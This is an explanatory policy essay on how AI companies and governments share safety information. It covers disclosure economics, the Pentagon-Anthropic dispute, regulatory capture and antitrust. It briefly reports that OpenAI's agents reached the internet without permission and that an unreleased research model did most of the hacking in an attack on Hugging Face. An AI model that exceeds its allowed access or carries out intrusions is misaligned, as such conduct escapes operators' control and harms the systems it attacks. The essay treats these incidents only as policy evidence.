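The NSA has proposed requiring security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography and giving itself a "first look" at significant findings, according to a Reuters report relayed in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026). The proposal would also limit customers' ability to search for cryptographic weaknesses with commercial AI. Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request. Under a first-look rule, an agency that might want to exploit a flaw would hear about it before the people who maintain the software, who are told first in ordinary coordinated disclosure.

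A pause also protects people only while nobody else makes the same discovery. Two American companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others can too. In May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind the American frontier. If Chinese developers are equally far behind in this kind of mathematics, they could match last summer's American work by early 2027, before Anthropic and OpenAI are due to finish their own switch. This is a rough guess, because the American companies used unreleased models, which may give them a longer lead, while a theft would shorten it. Still, secrecy seems unlikely to last until Britain's deadline in 2030.

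There was good reason not to name the algorithms at first, because rival codebreakers could use the names to decide where to look. That reason weakened once the NSA published guidance that let Valsorda make an informed guess. Foreign intelligence services can read the same guidance, so those still uninformed are mostly people who can't interpret it, such as a small-business owner deciding whether to replace equipment.

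Soghoian wants the government to speak mainly through NIST rather than the NSA, and to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly. The cryptographers could confirm which algorithms are weak and roughly what an attack would cost without explaining how it works. If the attack is already practical, the companies could prove it by solving a public challenge problem, since the answer wouldn't reveal the method. They could also agree on a publication date, as in software disclosure. It would have to allow much longer than 90 days, because replacing encryption takes years. Neither the companies nor the government has announced a date.

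## What companies and governments gain and lose by sharing

When Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in encryption, they withheld the names of the algorithms and the cost of an attack. Readers could not tell whether withholding these details protected the public or the companies. Economists have studied the same problem since the early 1980s, usually in cases where sellers know more about a product than buyers do. Their theory helps explain when a company will publish bad news about itself and which rules would make it do so more often.

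### Why silence should look like bad news

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) conclude that a company will reveal almost everything it knows, even without a law requiring it, if it can prove what it knows, can't lie about it and pays nothing to publish it.

Suppose every AI company has tested its model and has a safety score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely. If nobody published, the public would assume that each model had the average score, 0.5. Companies with scores above 0.5 would be underrated, so they would publish. The public would then know that the remaining scores were all below 0.5 and would assume an average of 0.25, so the companies between 0.25 and 0.5 would publish too. The assumed average would then fall to 0.125. This process, which economists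 call unravelling, would continue until every company had published except the one with the worst score, which would have nothing to gain by publishing.

AI companies don't reliably share safety information. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the usual safety document, and only two of the 16 companies that signed the 2023 promises showed that they had shared non-public information with government.

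### When a company may not have tested

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers one explanation for why companies can withhold bad results. The public often can't tell whether a silent company had a bad result or never ran the test, so companies with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for ones that didn't test.

Let *p* be the probability that a company has tested its model, and let *t* be the score that the public assumes when a company is silent. A tested company publishes if its score is above *t*. The silent companies are then a mixture. A fraction 1 − *p* of all companies never tested, and their models have an average safety of 1/2. Another fraction, *pt*, tested and scored below *t*, with an average of *t*/2. If the public guesses correctly, *t* equals the average of the whole silent group:

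*t* = [(1 − *p*) × 1/2 + *pt* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*].

Solving this for *t* gives

*t* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

Because the scores are spread evenly, *t* is also the share of tested companies that stay silent.

| Chance that a company has tested | Tested companies that stay silent | Hiding a bad result, out of 100 companies | Never tested, out of 100 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 21 | 50 |
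| 90% | 24% | 22 | 10 |
| 99% | 9% | 9 | 1 |

More testing makes each tested company more likely to publish, but it also produces more bad results to hide. These effects roughly cancel out when the chance of testing rises from 50% to 90%, so about as many companies hide a bad result at 90% as at 50%. The number peaks in between, at 25 in 100, when three-quarters of companies test. Far fewer companies hide bad results only when almost all of them test. At 99%, nine out of ten silent companies are hiding a bad result, so the public can treat silence as a sign of one.

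A law that requires testing therefore helps most if it covers nearly every frontier developer and the public knows that the tests took place. If everyone knows that *p* is 1, then *t* is 0 and the unravelling starts again, even without a duty to publish the results. If NIST had named the models that CAISI had evaluated by May 2026, the public could have distinguished a company that withheld CAISI's findings from one that was never tested. Naming the models would not have revealed the content of the tests.

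### What the theory leaves out

AI companies decide whether to test, whereas Dye treated testing as a matter of chance. If companies must publish every result but don't have to test, some will test less, as Kolt and colleagues feared. Requiring companies both to test and to publish the results works better than either requirement alone.

The theory also assumes that readers can verify what a company publishes, which they often can't. A real company has many test results rather than a single score, so it can run 20 tests and describe only the five that went well.

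*Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) showed that the unravelling can also stop if publishing harms the company that does it. In the example with even scores, suppose that every company has tested and that publishing does as much harm as losing 0.1 points of safety. A company with a score of *t* gains by publishing only if *t* − 0.1 is more than *t*/2, the average for companies at or below it. The companies below 0.2, a fifth of the total, will stay silent. For AI companies, the harms include revealing trade secrets and information that would help attackers. These are often good reasons for silence, so a company with a bad reason can give them instead.

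Withholding safety information hurts a company only if someone reacts to it. A bank may refuse to buy a model without a safety report, but most chatbot users have never read one.

### What companies gain and risk

Governments give companies expertise that they can't buy elsewhere. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs based on nuclear secrets, and CAISI showed OpenAI how to break into its own product. Government testing can also improve a company's reputation, since customers may take it as an endorsement even when the testers have refused to call the model safe.

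Working with officials also gives companies influence over the rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the administration's secret testing framework, while smaller developers couldn't see even the finished version. Governments are also large customers. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get clearance for top secret work.

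A company that shares information risks leaks, lawsuits that use its own reports as evidence, and delay. If it is three months ahead of its closest rival, a 30-day review uses up a third of that lead. The company bears these risks alone, while everyone benefits from the added safety, including competitors that share nothing.

### What governments gain and risk

Governments get early warning of dangers and time to prepare for them. They can also write better rules and use the models themselves.

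In return, governments take on some of the responsibility. If officials test a model and miss a flaw that later causes a disaster, the public will blame them as well as the developer. This gives agencies a reason to keep results secret. Dye's argument applies to them too, because outsiders can't tell whether a silent agency found nothing, found something terrible or never tested the model. Agencies also risk exposing their own secrets, and they may come to depend on companies for the staff and methods needed to check those companies.

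Governments promote the AI industry as well as test its models. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary used CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek to announce that American AI dominates. An equally thorough report on a dangerous flaw in an American model would embarrass an industry the department is supposed to help. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because of a similar conflict, since the commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

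### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government may want fewer restrictions on AI when it is buying the technology than when it is worrying about the dangers. These two roles came into conflict in early 2026.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic prohibited the Pentagon from using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but only by contract. It couldn't enforce these limits technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

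Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's proposals in a series of emails. He wrote that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that using it for surveillance might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He said the proposals came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Officials would welcome that kind of information in a testing partnership, but here the company was also using it to argue about a contract.

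On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said the Pentagon would otherwise label the company a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts or questions. The company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026 if they stood.

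The dispute also affected NNSA, which worked with Anthropic on safety. The agency sent the company stop-work orders and told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's AI. It isn't clear whether these instructions covered the nuclear classifier that NNSA and Anthropic built together.

Anthropic and the government continued to cooperate in other ways. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before announcing it, and news outlets soon reported that the NSA and NASA were starting to use the model.

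### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a separate court. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from whomever it liked, but found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising them in public. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

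The other case went to a federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The law in Lin's case concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system, while the law in this case, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as the customer needs. The majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, and that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version. The judges also concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

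The Pentagon had a serious practical argument that an army can't plan an operation around a tool that may stop working halfway through. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses.

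However, the evidence that Anthropic would interfere was weak. It was based partly on an executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. But Lin found no evidence that the company could change or shut down a model already running on the Pentagon's systems. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. The appeals court's best answer was that the Pentagon will also need future versions of Claude, which Anthropic will train.

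Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as aimed at deliberate subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing and being labelled a threat. Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

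An Anthropic executive's question about how a customer was using Claude later became evidence against the company. Hegseth didn't punish Anthropic for handing over a bad test result, so the dispute doesn't prove that candour about safety is dangerous for a company. But it gives other developers a reason to be vague when they doubt their model is reliable enough for a military task. In a filing to Lin's court, 38 people who work on AI warned that the government's actions could discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

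A simple precaution would be to write testing agreements that a purchasing dispute can't suspend. NNSA's work on nuclear risks protects the public whether or not the Pentagon buys Claude.

### How to recognise regulatory capture

In the Pentagon dispute, officials pressured a company. Critics of the industry more often fear regulatory capture, in which an industry steers public rules or the officials who oversee it towards its own interests.

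George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They may want subsidies or rules that keep new competitors out. They often succeed because the gains go to a few companies while the costs are spread across many people. If a rule costs each of 300 million people one dollar and gives a single company $300 million, the company will hire lobbyists and hardly anyone else will notice.

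Accusations of regulatory capture are easy to make because almost any rule helps some company. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that an accuser should explain what the public interest requires, show that policy has moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately worked for this change and plausibly caused it. Evidence that a company lobbied for a rule or likes the result isn't enough.

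Carpenter and Moss also described two directions capture can take. Established companies may seek strict rules that new competitors can't afford to follow, or they may weaken the rules that apply to them, which the book calls corrosive capture. People have accused AI developers of both, sometimes over the same proposal.

### What the developers proposed

Several developers published plans for federal law in 2026. Congress hasn't passed any of them, so nobody can yet show the change in policy that Carpenter and Moss require. Readers can still check each plan for provisions that would help the company more than the public.

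On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Eight days later, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, which proposed testing modelled on aviation regulation. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) responded with its own plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*.

Politico then published a confidential bill on 16 October that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). In November Amodei outlined another plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The plans differ most in what the government could do about a dangerous model:

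| Plan | Who would test or inspect | Government's power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | CAISI, before release; private auditors every year | None |
| Anthropic's framework, June | A testing system like the one for aircraft | Can block or reverse the release of a model that fails |
| ARI, August | Government examiners, possibly joined later by accredited private ones | Emergency order, which lapses after 72 hours unless officials go to court |
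| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Evaluators, who would need no licence | Only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei's plan, November | Outside testers, and evaluators inside the companies | Can block risky training |

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's blueprint went further than the voluntary system that existed in June. It would require developers to put the most capable models through a CAISI evaluation before release, and to publish the findings and how they responded. It also calls for whistleblower protections, security requirements for model weights, and penalties for companies that don't meet their duties. OpenAI wanted Congress to make CAISI permanent and give it enough money and access to classified computers.

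But CAISI could only recommend changes. If it missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, pointed out that the requirement would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI could meet its deadlines. An administration or a Congress friendly to the industry could weaken the law just by cutting CAISI's budget.

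OpenAI can reasonably reply that without a deadline, an understaffed agency could delay every release for months, and that the blueprint would introduce the evaluations only once CAISI was ready for them. A compromise would let CAISI extend the deadline once, if it published its reason.

OpenAI also wanted federal law to override state laws on the same risks, such as California's SB 53. Khan worried most that Congress could cancel the state laws in a day while CAISI might need years to develop the new tests, leaving the public with neither in the meantime. OpenAI wrote that the override should come with the federal framework "in place", which would answer Khan's objection if "in place" meant a working system and not just a signed law.

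To avoid the gap, ARI proposed that complying with the federal rule would satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. States could still require more. Developers would have to deal with differences between states, but they couldn't use a weaker federal law to avoid a state's requirements.

The blueprint doesn't define several important terms, including "severe risk". Khan compared this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, officials still hadn't settled which incidents count. OpenAI would let developers remove trade secrets and sensitive details from their public reports, and Khan noted that the annual audit wouldn't check whether they had removed too much. She suggested that a regulator receive the complete version confidentially, which Europe's rules already provide for.

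The incident-reporting duty would cover only deployed models, so it might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face six weeks later, in which an unreleased research model did most of the hacking. OpenAI did propose regular outside assessments of powerful models used internally, but an assessment every few months can't replace a prompt report of a break-in.

Two other requests resemble items on Stigler's list. OpenAI asked the government to invest in computing and energy for AI, and to stop agencies from using frontier models that hadn't been through a recognised evaluation. Both have public benefits. The evaluation rule, for example, would keep untested models out of nuclear agencies. Both would also bring money and customers to companies like OpenAI, which gives them a motive, but Carpenter and Moss would require more evidence than that to show regulatory capture.

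### Would the rules keep competitors out?

Khan described audits and evaluations as a tollbooth that a start-up would meet just as it reached the frontier. How much they would burden start-ups depends on compliance costs, which nobody has published. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would add 0.2% to the costs of a company that spends $10 billion a year on training, and 20% to the costs of one that spends $100 million.

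A threshold can reduce this burden. ARI would cover only developers that have both trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A start-up just above both thresholds would still pay proportionally more than its larger rivals, so the government might charge fees according to size.

Amodei's November plan drew the loudest accusations of capture. He proposed mandatory risk assessments and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

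A small company could find the compulsory assessments and resident evaluators hard to afford. The waiting period fits the accusation less well, because it would set the leading companies back most. A 90-day wait that applied only to American companies would use up more than a third of the eight-month lead over DeepSeek that CAISI estimated in May. Anthropic could still gain if the rule slowed an American rival more than itself, but a company trying to protect its position probably wouldn't choose this rule first.

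The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. They might see the same danger, or they might all want a less expensive race, so their agreement doesn't settle whether a slowdown is needed. Outsiders need test results to judge the danger itself.

### Did Anthropic weaken its own proposal?

Safety advocates called Anthropic's leaked October draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. In June, Khan had contrasted Anthropic's framework with OpenAI's blueprint because Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests. Under the October draft, the government would first have to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

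The change looks like corrosive capture, since the company publicly asked for firm regulation and privately circulated something softer. But a draft bill is also part of a negotiation, and Anthropic may have thought Congress wouldn't pass anything stronger. A month later, Amodei publicly asked for the government to have the power to block risky training, which goes further than the draft.

Court review isn't a weakness in itself. After the export controls of June and the dispute with the Pentagon, any developer would want a judge to review an order that could close its business. ARI, which has no models to sell, also proposed judicial review and a demanding standard of evidence. Under its plan, though, an emergency order would take effect immediately, and officials would have 72 hours to ask a court to extend it. This would protect the public while the judge decided. If officials had to win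 in court first, people could use the model until the judge ruled.

### Safeguards against capture

OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with several groups, including frontier developers. Khan accepted that this might be the fastest way to build them, because the government lacks the companies' access, methods and talent. But an agency that keeps updating its standards is continually open to influence from whoever understands the technology best, usually the company being tested. She recommended public consultation and a written reason for each change.

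Under ARI's proposal, developers could advise on safety standards, but the government would write them and could never lower the level of protection. Private examiners might help later, under several restrictions. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator instead of paying examiners directly, and no examiner could earn more than a set share of its revenue from any one developer. In the final phase, the developer would choose one examiner for each type of risk and the government would assign another. If their findings differed markedly, the regulator would investigate. The White House accord of September applies none of these safeguards to its outside auditors.

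ARI also wanted to limit movement of staff between the examiners and the companies they examine. OpenAI, by contrast, proposed temporary government postings for experienced AI engineers. The government needs people who know how frontier models work, and most of them have worked at one of a handful of companies. But an engineer who expects to return to OpenAI in a year may be reluctant to criticise it. A reasonable compromise would allow the postings but bar engineers from testing models made by a former or likely future employer. Because there are so few frontier developers, this would leave some engineers with little to test.

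ARI's plan would also address the problem that Dye described. Every covered developer would have to file quarterly reports on how far AI had automated its research, so a company couldn't stay silent by pretending it had nothing to measure. Developers would also have to report important changes within four business days. The plan would not penalise anyone for a truthful disclosure alone, but it would give companies no immunity from lawsuits. The public would see much less than officials, mainly summaries about safety and oversight and a yearly report that combines the companies' data.

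### Antitrust law and the Frontier Model Forum

Developers can also warn one another directly, as long as they don't break competition law. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argued that fear of an antitrust case may discourage useful cooperation even where the fear is mistaken. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what the industry could do together. That same year, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies with less official guidance.

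American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of them outright, such as price fixing, and for most others they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. The legal risk therefore depends on what the companies share or agree to do:

- If OpenAI tells Google about a new jailbreak, both can repair their safeguards and neither learns much about the other's business. The risk is low.
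- If they exchange test results for unreleased models, each may learn how far ahead the other is and when it plans to launch. They could then compete less hard without ever agreeing to.
- If they agree to delay their next models, customers lose a product that they would otherwise have had. Felstead listed restrictions on output among the main antitrust concerns, yet a joint pause may be the most valuable form of cooperation if a danger is serious.

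A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a fairly similar argument.

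The Frontier Model Forum gives companies a safer way to share some information, because an intermediary can remove commercial details before passing on a warning. Felstead listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum runs a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

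The sharing is voluntary, and Felstead found very few public details about how it works. Outsiders can't tell how many warnings members have exchanged, or whether OpenAI told other members in May 2026 that its agents were reaching the internet without permission. A warning then might have led Anthropic to check its own records two months earlier than it did. The Forum could publish how many warnings members send each year, and how quickly they send them, without describing any flaw.

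Felstead also considered direct cooperation between companies, such as testing each other's models, which OpenAI and Anthropic tried in 2025. He proposed that the government issue guidance or that Congress adapt existing laws on joint research and information sharing. Congress set a close precedent in computer security in 2015, when it gave companies an antitrust exemption for exchanging information about cyber threats. In its blueprint, OpenAI asked for similar legal certainty for sharing information about threats, test methods and lessons from incidents.

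An antitrust exemption would be useful, but the largest developers could also use it to hide an agreement to divide up the market. Congress could reduce that risk by listing the subjects companies may discuss, excluding prices, customers and release dates, and requiring companies to send the government a copy of what they share. The September accord has no such limits. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to write standards. President Trump signed it too, but a president can't exempt companies from antitrust law. His Justice Department could decline to bring a case, but a state or a smaller competitor could still sue.

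Companies run less risk when each responds separately to the government. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all reportedly paused their research on breaking encryption at the NSA's request, which doesn't require an agreement among them. A waiting period set by law, like the one Amodei proposed, would also make an agreement unnecessary, because every covered company would have to wait.
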